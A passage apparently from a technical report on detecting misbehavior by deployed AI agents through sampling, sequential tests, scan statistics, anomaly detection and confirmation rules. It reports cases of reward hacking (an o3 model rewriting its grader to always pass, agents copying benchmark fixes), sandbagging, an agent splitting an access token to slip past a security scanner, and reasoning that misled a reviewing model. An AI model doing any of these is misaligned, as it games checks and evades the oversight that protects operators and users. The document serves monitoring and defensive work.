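A change in one group of agents can be hard to detect in the overall flag rate. Suppose the organization has 50 groups of equal size, and the flag rate doubles from 1% to 2% in one of them. The overall rate rises only to 1.02%, which by the simple formula takes eight years to detect. If reviewers read 40 trajectories a day from each group and keep a separate CUSUM for each, they need about 78 days. If they knew which group to watch and read only that one, they would need 1.6 days. Li found a similar effect with real and simulated scores. Separate tests for each topic detected a mild decline in one topic that a test on the pooled scores never detected.

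Statisticians have developed rules that use the results so far to decide which group to look at next. With these rules, reviewers follow up the first hints of trouble instead of keeping to a fixed division of the budget.

In *round-robin CUSUM*, reviewers stay with one group until its W reaches the threshold or falls to zero. If it falls to zero, they move to the next group. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer, 2024) analyzes this rule. In the example with 50 groups, reviewers move on after the first review if it is clean. If it produces a flag, they stay with the group until about 70 clean reviews have canceled out the flag.

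Finding the right group takes longer than confirming the change. Even in the affected group, only about one visit in 100 leads to an alarm, because most visits begin with a clean review and many that begin with a flag still end without an alarm. A full round of the groups takes about 160 reviews, so the search lasts about 16,000 reviews, or eight days, and confirmation adds less than two days. The total of about ten days is much better than 78, but six times the 1.6 days given by the delay formula. The formula leaves out the search time because it becomes unimportant when false alarms are extremely rare.

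*Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (Zhang and Mei, 2020) uses *Thompson sampling*, which adds some randomness to the choice of which groups to observe. The method keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts total for each group. An unobserved group's total rises by 1 at each step, as if its data had been neutral, so the group is eventually observed again. The analyst can add a random amount to each total, based on prior beliefs about where trouble is likely, and then observes the groups with the highest results. The method raises an alarm when the sum of the largest totals, without the random amounts, reaches a threshold.

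Zhang and Mei simulated 100 data streams, of which they could observe 10 at a time. The average in one stream rose by 1.5 standard deviations. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, their method took about 19 steps to detect the change, compared with 36 and 72 for two earlier methods. If the analyst had correctly guessed which ten streams would include the one that changed, detection took only 12 steps. An organization could apply this method by choosing 10 of 100 groups each day and reading 200 trajectories from each. If the flag rate doubled in one group, the signal would be somewhat weaker than in the simulation, so detection might take three weeks or more.

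A weakness of round-robin CUSUM is that reviewers can get stuck in a group with a slight change while a large one goes unnoticed elsewhere. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, address this with *UCB-CUSUM*. At each step, the analyst observes the group with the highest value of

average evidence of change + √(4v × ln(w) / N),

where N is the number of recent looks at that group and v reflects how variable the evidence is. The second term favors groups with few looks. The averages start afresh every w steps, because otherwise the analyst would keep returning to whichever group looked most suspicious before the change. In simulations with two slight changes and one large one among ten streams, this rule was faster than round-robin CUSUM and several others.

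Their settings wouldn't transfer directly to agent reviews. With an average run length of 200,000 reviews, w would be only about 20 steps, too few to look at each of 50 groups even once, and most sets of 20 reviews would contain no flag. The method works better when each look gives substantial evidence, which a batch of reviews or a screen's score for a whole group might provide.

*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, 2026) gives the newest of these rules, *Decaying-ε-FOCuS*, which doesn't require the analyst to know how large the change will be. The analyst usually observes the group with the strongest evidence of any change, but sometimes picks one at random. With M groups, the probability of a random pick is M divided by the cube root of the time since the estimated change, capped at 1.

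With 50 groups, every pick would be random for the first 125,000 reviews after the estimated change, or about two months, so during that time the rule would be no faster than an even split. In simulations with ten streams, the rule's delays were between 1.3 and 3 times the theoretical minimum, approaching it as the threshold rose. But those thresholds ran from 1,000 to 10,000, and a threshold of only about 12 is needed for an average run length of 200,000 reviews. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how the rule compares with the minimum at practical settings.

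| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin CUSUM | Chosen average run length; shortest possible delay in the limit if one group changes, or if all affected groups change equally | Known behavior before and after the change; groups may be related at any one moment, but results are independent over time |
| Thompson sampling | A minimum average run length; no proven limit on the delay | Independent groups; a rough idea of the size of the change |
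| UCB-CUSUM | Chosen average run length; shortest possible delay in the limit, even if groups change by different amounts | Independent groups; known behavior before and after the change |
| Decaying-ε-FOCuS | A minimum average run length; approximately the shortest delay in the limit, for a change at the start of monitoring | Independent groups with the same known behavior at first; exactly one group changes, by an unknown but fixed amount |

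"In the limit" means as false alarms become extremely rare. In practice, reviewers in the running example should read a few more trajectories from any group that produces a flag and return regularly to groups that look clean.

### What contagion changes

Most of these results assume that groups are independent and that a change stays the same size. Contagion violates both assumptions. A case in one group makes cases more likely in the groups that read its files, and the number of affected groups and the rate in each both rise over time.

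The limits on false alarms may still hold, because they concern the time before any misbehavior, but an update to the reviewing model could raise false flags in every group on the same day. The results on detection delay no longer apply. Growth can make detection faster than the formulas imply, but a group's clean record also goes out of date quickly. A rule that keeps reviewers in the first affected group could confirm the problem without showing where it has spread, so once a group looks suspicious, reviewers should also sample the groups in contact with it.

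Some models allow a change to spread. In *Quickest Detection of Growing Dynamic Anomalies in Networks* (2019), an anomaly begins at a known number of nodes, moves around the network and grows by one node at a time at unknown moments. *SpreadDetect* (2023) describes a change that starts at one node and spreads to its neighbors, where the signal may be very small at first. Its method estimates the source and the starting time, which could help an organization trace an outbreak after finding it. Both models use data from the whole network, whereas the invented organization reads one trajectory in 500 and may not know which agents are in contact.

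### Scan statistics

Disease surveillance offers another way to find a problem that is concentrated somewhere. A scan statistic searches many overlapping windows for the one with the most surprising excess of cases. A window can be a period, an area or both, such as the past five days in three neighboring districts. In the version that Martin Kulldorff developed in the 1990s, which health agencies use widely, the score of a window with more cases than expected is

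c × ln(c/e) + (C − c) × ln((C − c)/(C − e)),

where c is the number of cases in the window, e the number expected there, and C the total.

The highest score will look impressive even if nothing is wrong, because the analyst has searched so many windows. To correct for this, the analyst has a computer scatter the same number of cases at random, perhaps 999 times, and records the highest score each time. If the highest score in the real data is above all of these, a result that extreme would occur by chance only about 1 time in 1,000 if there were no true cluster.

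For agents, a window might be all runs that used a particular prompt version, tool or shared folder during the past month. Suppose 60,000 random reviews over 30 days produce 612 flags instead of the usual 600, an increase too small to stand out. But suppose 15 of those flags come from agents that share one folder and account for 0.5% of all activity. That group would normally produce about 3 flags. Its score is 12, and even among 10,000 such groups, the probability that at least one would get 15 or more flags by chance is below 1%.

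The 12 extra flags correspond to about 250 cases a day, a level that was practically impossible to detect from the overall count. Unconfirmed flags can therefore reveal a fairly small problem if it is concentrated in a group the organization has defined. In this example, agents misbehave in about 5% of the group's runs. If the same cases were spread evenly over all agents, no scan would find them.

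Scans can also detect clusters in time. Suppose the organization wrongly confirms an average of one case every five days. The chance of four confirmed cases within any given three-day period is then only about 0.3%, but a year contains more than 360 overlapping periods of that length, so chance alone could easily produce such a cluster every year or two. Repeating the scan every day creates the same problem as repeating a significance test. If the team raises an alarm only when the corrected chance is below 1 in 100, it can expect roughly one false alarm every 100 days.

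In a network, a window can be an agent and every other agent within one or two links of it. The analyst needs some limit like this on the windows' shapes because the number of possible connected groups grows enormously with the size of the network. If reviewers read more of some groups' activity than others', the expected counts have to reflect that too.

An organization can also scan records that nobody has reviewed, such as a log of which runs write to which shared folders. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a scan for sudden activity in one folder could have flagged the message board before anyone read a trajectory. However, harmless projects can make a new folder busy just as quickly.

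## Finding kinds of misbehavior nobody has defined

Reviewers may not flag a new kind of misbehavior, so counting flags can miss it. In SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents fix real software bugs, some agents copied the official fix from the project's version history, which the test had left accessible. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed a strong AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, an example of an agent looking at this history and asked whether anything was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but recognized the trick once the researchers described it.

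This is a single example, and programmers routinely consult version histories. Still, an organization can't assume that reviewers who catch 80% of familiar misbehavior will do as well with something new. If they recognize only 1% of the new cases they read, they will read about 100 of them for each one they flag. In the running example, the misbehavior would then average about 17,000 cases a day when first detected, instead of 227. Bringing that back to 227 would take 160,000 reviews a day.

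### Why a list of known misbehaviors falls short

Many organizations give their reviewers a list of failures to look for. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) calls a reviewer "taxonomy-conditioned" if it can report only the failures on its list, however obvious the others are. The list may also be a poor match for the agents' actual failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early list that left out the failures that dominated the project's own records.

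Broad categories can hide a new kind of misbehavior. *ProbeAgent* (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight fixed categories and put 264 of them in "incomplete". Ten cases of something new would hardly change that total. Grouping the failures by the specific problem split those 264 among 163 groups, none with more than 11 failures.

Training a monitor on known misbehavior can make it worse at finding other kinds. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, trained a small language model to recognize safety violations in code, such as insecure programs. Its miss rate for these fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task rose from 49% to 86%. A version trained on all the researchers' data still missed 70% of the loophole cases.

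Reviewers can also work without a list, by starting from signs that something went wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then decide whether the model had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Nobody told the judges which failures to expect, but their findings matched known differences between three models. For agents, the sign might be a person stopping a run or undoing its changes. But a misbehavior that no user notices leaves no such sign. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied such failures in a working agent system, where no detector flagged a problem and people discovered the failures hours to months later.

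### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

Zhong and colleagues built a tool, Hodoscope, that looks for misbehavior without a definition of it. It relies on misbehavior being more common in some groups of trajectories than in others, perhaps because only the newest model has learned a trick. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. Hodoscope works in five steps:

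1. It splits each trajectory into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. A language model summarizes what the agent did in about ten words, and why in about ten more. It leaves out the names of files and projects, so that searches for a function in two different programs get nearly the same summary.
3. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, and the tool flattens the embeddings into a two-dimensional map on which similar actions lie close together.
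4. For each group, the tool compares how densely its actions fill each part of the map with the average for the other groups.
5. It picks actions for a person to read, favoring those from parts of the map where the group is overrepresented.

At a point p on the map, the comparison for group g is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f_h(p),

where f is a group's density, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over all the other groups. The tool first picks the action with the highest Δ. After that, it multiplies a weight that rises with Δ by the distance to the nearest action already picked, and takes the action with the highest result. The distance keeps the reviewer from reading the same pattern again and again. The tool never labels anything as misbehavior, so the person has to judge.

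The researchers tried Hodoscope on three datasets. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that the test's designers removed from software projects. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. The last two columns give the average number of actions a person reads before reaching a case.

| Test | Group examined | Compared with | Misbehavior, as a share of the group's actions | Hodoscope | Random order |
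|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5, 940 actions | 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks, 26,375 actions | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder, 4,006 actions | Four other models | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The problems in ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench were already known, but the one in Commit0 was not. The designers had removed the code but left it in the version history, where agents could copy it. After the maintainers closed this gap, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and it took nearly four times as long to finish. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. These changes are much stronger evidence of cheating than an odd cluster on a map.

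These tests were easier than finding a new misbehavior in live activity. The count began with the right group already chosen and assumed that the reviewer would recognize the first case on sight. Even the rarest misbehavior made up 1.1% of actions, so someone reading at random would have found a case within about a hundred actions. In the running example, only one trajectory in 100,000 contains the misbehavior on the first day. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few trajectories may not form a visible cluster, and that the comparison helps little when all groups misbehave equally often.

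Cost is another limit. Processing about 11,900 actions cost the researchers roughly $35. At 50 actions per trajectory, processing the invented organization's whole output would cost about $150,000 a day, whereas 2,000 full reviews at $3 each cost $6,000. Spending another $6,000 on this processing would cover about 40,000 trajectories. After ten days of growth, that sample would contain about 13 cases, which could easily be missed among two million actions. Cheaper models did nearly as well in the tests, so an organization could probably afford to cover more.

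*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that saves money by skipping the summaries. It embeds the text of every step directly, groups the embeddings into clusters, and has a language model read only a few steps from each cluster to name it. Skipping the summaries may make misbehavior slower to find. Without them, Hodoscope needed 31 actions instead of 3 to reach the first case in SWE-bench, because actions tended to cluster by project or tool instead of by purpose.

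### Measuring what is unusual

Hodoscope is one form of anomaly detection. Other forms compare each trajectory with past behavior or look for trajectories that resemble few others.

Comparing an agent's activity with its past requires a record of normal runs. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the tools an agent calls, their order, and their inputs and outputs, so it works even when the agent's reasoning is hidden. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested a similar idea on 656 runs of Claude models. On well-defined tasks, it identified misbehavior from the number, order and variety of tool calls, with no false flags. The method failed on vague tasks, which can be done in many legitimate ways and so have no single normal run to compare with. On those tasks, a 30% slice of misaligned runs looked normal until the testers compared the agents' outputs.

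A density method gives a high score to a trajectory in a sparse region, for example one that is far from its tenth-nearest neighbor. This works on the first day of the running example. Each of the 10 cases has only nine others like it, so its tenth-nearest neighbor is a different kind of trajectory. The next day there are about 14 cases, and the tenth-nearest neighbor of each is another case, so the misbehavior no longer looks unusual.

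The organization can avoid this by comparing new trajectories with a fixed record from before the misbehavior began. The misbehavior then still looks unusual however common it becomes. But so does all other new activity, including work with each new tool or project, so harmless anomalies keep accumulating. Updating the record removes them, but it may also make the misbehavior look normal.

Most unusual activity is harmless, so an anomaly alone doesn't show misbehavior. Suppose half of all cases of misbehavior rank among the day's 1,000 most unusual trajectories. On the first day, those trajectories would include 5 cases and 995 harmless ones. That is still 500 times as many cases as a random sample of the same size would be expected to contain, so the anomalies are worth reading.

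Standard tools may also measure the wrong kind of difference. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that common anomaly detectors were fast but missed differences in meaning between agents' plans. Zhong and colleagues tested a clustering method that ranks actions by how poorly they fit the other groups' clusters. In SWE-bench, the first case appeared after 87 actions, three times as many as with random reading, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the method's settings. The method couldn't distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that one group repeated many times.

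Comparing versions of a model focuses on repeated patterns, but the versions may be doing different work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, remove this difference by replaying real ChatGPT conversations. They cut a conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new misbehavior. The researchers found that such an audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools may depend on files and websites that have since changed.

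### Misbehavior visible only across many trajectories

Some misbehavior looks ordinary in every trajectory that contains it, as when one agent saved the customer records and another published them. Attackers sometimes arrange this deliberately. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful task among many accounts so that each transcript looks benign.

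A reviewer might reasonably overlook an agent opening a password file while fixing a login problem. But if 300 unrelated runs open the same file on the same day, something is probably directing them to it. Reviewers who read one run in 500 would usually see at most one of them, while a search of the whole log could count them all in seconds.

It is hard to know what to search for, so Dar's system uses clusters to suggest questions and database queries to answer them. An analyst who notices a growing cluster of steps that open credential files can ask which runs the steps came from, when they began and what else those runs had in common. Dar warns that the system would need modification to handle groups of cooperating agents, so it could miss coordination like that in the Hugging Face intrusion.

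The same problem can arise within one long trajectory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The agent then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so Hodoscope, which examines single actions, might miss the sequence.

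### Splitting reviews among known, unusual and random activity

An organization has to decide how much of its review budget to spend on anomalies. Suppose it can choose among the trajectories that a screen for known misbehavior ranks highest, the most unusual trajectories, and random ones. Assume that the screen's top 1,000 include half the cases of a familiar misbehavior, and that the 600 most unusual trajectories include a tenth of the cases of a new misbehavior that looks unusual. Reviewers recognize 80% of the familiar cases they read, but only 40% of the new ones. The table gives the mean number of cases a day at first detection.

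| Daily reviews | Familiar misbehavior | New and unusual-looking | New and ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 227 | 443 | 443 |
| 1,000 known-risk, 1,000 random | 11 | 880 | 880 |
| 1,000 known-risk, 1,000 unusual | 11 | 19 | Never found |
| 1,000 known-risk, 600 unusual, 400 random | 11 | 19 | 2,180 |

The known-risk reviews protect against old problems returning. Moving 600 of the random reviews to unusual trajectories means finding unusual-looking misbehavior about 11 days sooner, but it delays finding ordinary-looking misbehavior by less than three days. Only the remaining random reviews protect against new misbehavior that looks like normal work.

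The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but reviewing the most unusual trajectories can be worthwhile even if it finds a smaller share of the cases. The 600 most unusual trajectories are 0.06% of the total, so if they contain more than 0.06% of the cases, reading them finds more than reading 600 random ones would on average. These reviews could still waste time if the same odd but harmless job tops the ranking every day. Reviewers can limit this by taking only a few trajectories from each cluster, or by drawing trajectories at random with higher chances for higher scores. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends the second approach to insurers, whose fraud data can be biased in the same way as the banks'.

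### From a discovery to something countable

Before an organization can measure how common a newly found misbehavior is, it needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. "Looks at the version history" would be too broad a definition of the SWE-bench trick, because it includes ordinary debugging. "Copies the solution from the version history instead of working it out" is better, though a reviewer has to read more than one action to apply it.

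The next step is to write a check. In Dar's system, the check runs on every new batch of trajectories and can be a text search, a database query or a yes-or-no question for a model. Williams and colleagues write a grading prompt for each new type of misbehavior and then freeze it, which keeps later counts comparable.

Adding the discovery to an existing reviewer's instructions is riskier. Zhong and colleagues gave AI monitors six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope. The examples helped two weaker models but hurt GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest monitor they tested. When allowed to flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and only 58% with them. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on particular tricks. Running a separate check for the new behavior is therefore safer than changing the general reviewer's instructions.

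The organization should count the behavior in fresh data because, as with scan statistics, a search through many patterns finds some that stand out only by chance. If 1,000 harmless patterns each occur five times on average in a sample from a new model version, the most frequent one will probably occur 13 or 14 times, but only around five times in the next sample. Measuring the check's sensitivity also requires fresh examples, because its author will have adjusted the check until it caught the original ones.

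When its long-running agent misbehaved, OpenAI paused access and built new safeguards. It then tested them by replaying a small set of the incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. But these incidents had inspired the safeguards, so the replay couldn't show how well they would handle different ones. OpenAI then restored access and observed no serious circumvention over several weeks. This was a fairer test, but only of misbehavior that somebody would have noticed.

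Simulated data may not be enough either. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release, the same grader found it in 35.2 of every 100,000, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

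## False alarms, confirmation and follow-up

When misbehavior is rare, most flags are false even if the reviewers are good. In the running example, random reviews first find the new misbehavior when it has reached an average of 227 cases a day. At that level, a day's 2,000 reviews produce about 0.36 correct flags and 20 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

The odds that a random trajectory is a case are then about 1 to 4,400. Reviewers flag 80% of cases and 1% of innocent trajectories, so a flag multiplies the odds by 80, to about 1 to 55. If a second reviewer has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, a second flag multiplies the odds by 80 again, to about 1.45 to 1. A trajectory that both reviewers flag counts as a confirmed case, and it has a 59% chance of being a real case.

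The second reading adds little work because only about 20 flags a day need it. But it lowers overall sensitivity to 64%, which raises the average number of cases a day at first detection from 227 to about 280, an increase equal to 15 hours of growth.

Computer security teams had this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. The installation had one security officer to handle alarms,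 whereas an organization with AI reviewers can have another model reread every flag first.

### Why the second reader should be different

Two readings of a trajectory by the same model are not independent. If the model wrongly flags a harmless trajectory once, perhaps because the agent was testing a security tool with permission, it will probably do so again. Suppose one false flag in ten comes from a trajectory that the model would flag every time. The second reading then confirms about two false flags a day instead of 0.2, and only about 12% of confirmed cases are real.

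Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because a trajectory that the first reader clears never reaches the second. After Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had an AI reviewer check more than 140,000 transcripts. Klain (2026) reports in *Confidently Incorrect* that the reviewer believed the environment was simulated because of Claude's reasoning. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results.

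Hiding the reasoning from all reviewers would make them miss other misbehavior. METR's *MALT* (2025), which describes a set of labeled agent transcripts, found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects that sandbagging often leaves no trace in the agent's output. An organization could instead hide the reasoning in a random half of its reviews. If reviewers flagged far more trajectories in that half, the agents' explanations might be misleading reviewers who see them.

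Having a second model, from another developer, reread each flag is a cheap improvement. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* suggests a combination of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models that costs $0.89 per reading. At that price, rereading 20 flags would cost about $18 a day, compared with $6,000 for 2,000 full reviews at $3 each. Long trajectories would cost more to reread.

The organization also has to check which model read the logs. In *How good are slop vestigators* (2026), a test of AI models as investigators of agent logs, Claude Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through two of three 30-minute runs and all three two-hour runs. A company that used Opus 4.8 as its first reader and Opus 5 as its second could end up with Opus 4.8 in both roles.

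The second reader's instructions matter too. While refining the rubrics for the study of real coding sessions, Zhang had GPT-5.6 Sol check every case flagged as severe. The model wrote the strongest argument that the misbehavior was absent, then decided whether to overturn the first judgment. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics. Having to argue the other side may make a verifier less likely to repeat the first reader's mistake, though it isn't independent, because it sees the first judgment.

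### A test of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson ran their pilot in October 2026 on METR's transcripts, which come from agents doing software and research tasks. They tested two models that METR had already tried, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behavior by agents working for real users.

The strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging in METR's transcripts, at a false-positive rate of 5%. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system to solve programming problems. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the scoring function so that it would always pass. Every auditor recognized this as reward hacking, but they missed some trickier cases.

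OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the pilot. If the auditors had 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio would correspond to misbehavior in about 4% of transcripts. In the running example, with 227 cases a day, auditors with the same error rates would raise about 275 false alarms for every real catch.

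Real misbehavior may also be harder to recognize than METR's examples. METR got its sandbagging transcripts by telling a model to sabotage tasks, then had another model remove mentions of this instruction from the reasoning. It warns that many of them are obvious. The dataset also can't show that a reviewer rarely raises false flags. People had checked 1,014 of the benign transcripts, and a reviewer that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or six false flags in 2,000 daily reviews.

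Hall and Thompson think auditors are better suited to estimating prevalence than to catching every case. That limitation matters less to an organization that needs to find only the first case and can confirm its flags. At the auditors' error rates, 2,000 reviews produce about 100 false flags a day. An independent second reading leaves five, and a third leaves one every four days. All three readings together catch only 51% of cases, but they would still find the growing misbehavior when it had reached, on average, about 350 cases a day, little more than a day later than a single reading would.

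The conclusion about prevalence holds for misbehavior that occurs in a few percent of trajectories. At 0.02%, the Rogan–Gladen correction for review errors gives estimates too noisy to use, so it is easier to discover the misbehavior than to measure how common it is.

Reviewers may also improve with training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. At first, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used models with nothing to find as half of the training targets. They found that these benign targets were necessary to keep false positives low. The trained auditor matched the much larger Opus 4.6 overall and scored 99.6 out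 of 100 on avoiding false positives. Reading logs is a different job from questioning a model, but a log reviewer trained only on misbehavior could easily learn to make up findings too.

### Choosing an alarm rule by its costs

A confirmed case is weaker evidence than the 59% figure suggests, because that figure applies only when there are already 227 cases a day. When there is no misbehavior, two independent readings still confirm an innocent trajectory about once every five days. If a new misbehavior begins once every 100 days on average, there will be about 20 false confirmations for each real discovery.

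The organization can wait for several confirmed cases of the same kind. The table assumes that the organization sorts misbehavior into 20 kinds and that false confirmations are spread evenly among them. The last column also assumes that one new misbehavior appears every 100 days.

| Raise an alarm at | False alarms | Mean cases a day at the alarm | Mean total cases by then | Share of alarms that are real |
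|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first confirmed case | Every 5 days | 280 | 780 | 5% |
| Two of the same kind within a week | Every 11 weeks | 550 | 1,560 | 44% |
| Three of the same kind within a week | Every 6 years | 820 | 2,340 | 96% |

Waiting for a second case before investigating gives the misbehavior about two more days to spread but cuts false alarms by a factor of about 16. The right choice depends on the cost of an investigation and the harm that each case does. Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time. Over 100 days, investigating after one case leads to about $100,000 of unnecessary investigations. Waiting for a second reduces that to about $6,000 but allows 780 more cases, so it is cheaper if each case does less than about $120 of harm. Waiting for a third is cheaper still if the harm is below about $8 per case.

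An organization should therefore use different alarm rules for different kinds of misbehavior. One confirmed attack on another company justifies an alarm, but the organization can wait for a third case of exaggerated progress reports before raising one.

False confirmations are unlikely to be spread evenly across jobs. If one harmless job accounts for half of them, that job alone will trigger the two-case rule about once a month. Someone can investigate it once and record why it is harmless, but if it is then exempted from review, misbehavior in that job could go unnoticed.

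Organizations can also set the threshold as a probability. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s, in which the analyst assumes a chance that a change begins on any given day. After each new result, the analyst updates the probability that a change has already happened and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, such as 90%. If the assumptions are right, at most 10% of alarms will be false. The worse a day's delay is compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold should be. In the example, a 90% threshold would mean waiting for about three confirmed cases. Unlike a CUSUM threshold, this one requires an estimate of how often new misbehavior starts, which an organization with few past incidents can only guess.

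### Alarms that people ignore

A false alarm also makes people less likely to act on the next alarm. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but cited research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. By that standard, only the three-case rule in the table would keep the staff's trust.

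Suppose 19 out of 20 alarms are false, and staff therefore dismiss half of the real ones. They will then act, on average, at the second real alarm, after about 1,560 cases. That is no better than the two-case rule, which produces fewer false alarms.

Reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed automated warnings about the environments in which it trains models as false positives and left flawed environments in use, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). New environments were arriving faster than the company could vet them, and flagged ones waited in a queue for human review. Anthropic eventually froze its production environments for about a month and required every one to be recertified. Checks flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. At that rate, the warnings can't have been nearly as unreliable as flags for a one-in-a-million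 event. The account doesn't establish that earlier false alarms caused the dismissals, and the backlog may have mattered as much.

Public health departments have the same problem with software that scans emergency-room visits for outbreaks, because most of its alerts have innocent explanations. Staff usually look first for a data error or a change in reporting, and contact hospitals only if the increase in visits remains unexplained.

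*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) notes that acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals. Another option for agent monitors is to match the response to the strength of the evidence.

An action is worthwhile if its cost is less than the harm it would prevent in a real case, multiplied by the probability that the case is real. Holding an agent's output for an hour might cost $50 and prevent $2,000 of harm, so it makes sense at any probability above 2.5%. A sensible sequence might be:

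1. After a single flag, have a different model reread the trajectory.
2. After one confirmed case, preserve the logs, hold the agent's output and read related trajectories.
3. After a second related case, call in a person and restrict the tool or shared folder involved.
4. Once a person has verified that the misbehavior is spreading, stop the affected agents or withdraw the model version.

Severe cases should skip steps. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute limit for possible violations of a critical security boundary puts the burden on staff to show that a flag is false.

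### Testing many behaviors and groups

An organization that checks 50 groups of agents for 20 kinds of misbehavior each day runs 1,000 tests. With a 5% significance level for each test, it can expect about 50 false alarms a day.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% a day, the organization acts only on a result that had less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of arising by chance in a single test. In the running example, the chance of a false confirmation of a given kind in a given group is about 1 in 5,000 a day, so one confirmed case isn't enough to act on. Two confirmed cases of that kind in the same group on the same day are enough, because the chance that both are false confirmations is about 1 in 50 million.

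False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the average share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In the standard method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the analyst ranks the results from least to most likely to occur by chance. With 1,000 tests and a tolerated share of 10%, the limit on that likelihood is 0.01% for the first result, 0.02% for the second and so on. The analyst finds the last result within its limit and raises an alarm for it and every result ranked before it.

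Suppose the five smallest chances are 0.002%, 0.008%, 0.02%, 0.035% and 0.12%. The first four are within their limits, so the organization raises four alarms. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would produce only two, because it applies the 0.01% limit to every result.

This suits a day when many things have gone wrong, such as after a major model update. On a quiet day every alarm is false, so tolerating a 10% share of false alarms allows a false alarm on up to one quiet day in ten. If most days are quiet, a limit of 1% is more practical. The standard method also assumes that the tests are independent or tend to rise together, and it doesn't correct for repeating the whole procedure every day.

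### Reading related trajectories

After one confirmed case, the best place to look for more is in the trajectories connected to it. Reading them also helps settle whether the first case was real.

| Link to the confirmed case | What to read | What more cases would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt or skill | Other runs that used it, preferably for different users | A faulty instruction |
| Shared memory or folder | Runs that wrote to it or read from it, earliest first | A harmful note that may still affect new agents |
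| Message partners | Agents that sent it messages beforehand or received them afterwards | Contagion, and the direction of spread |
| Same model version | Random runs of that version and the previous one | A fault introduced by training |

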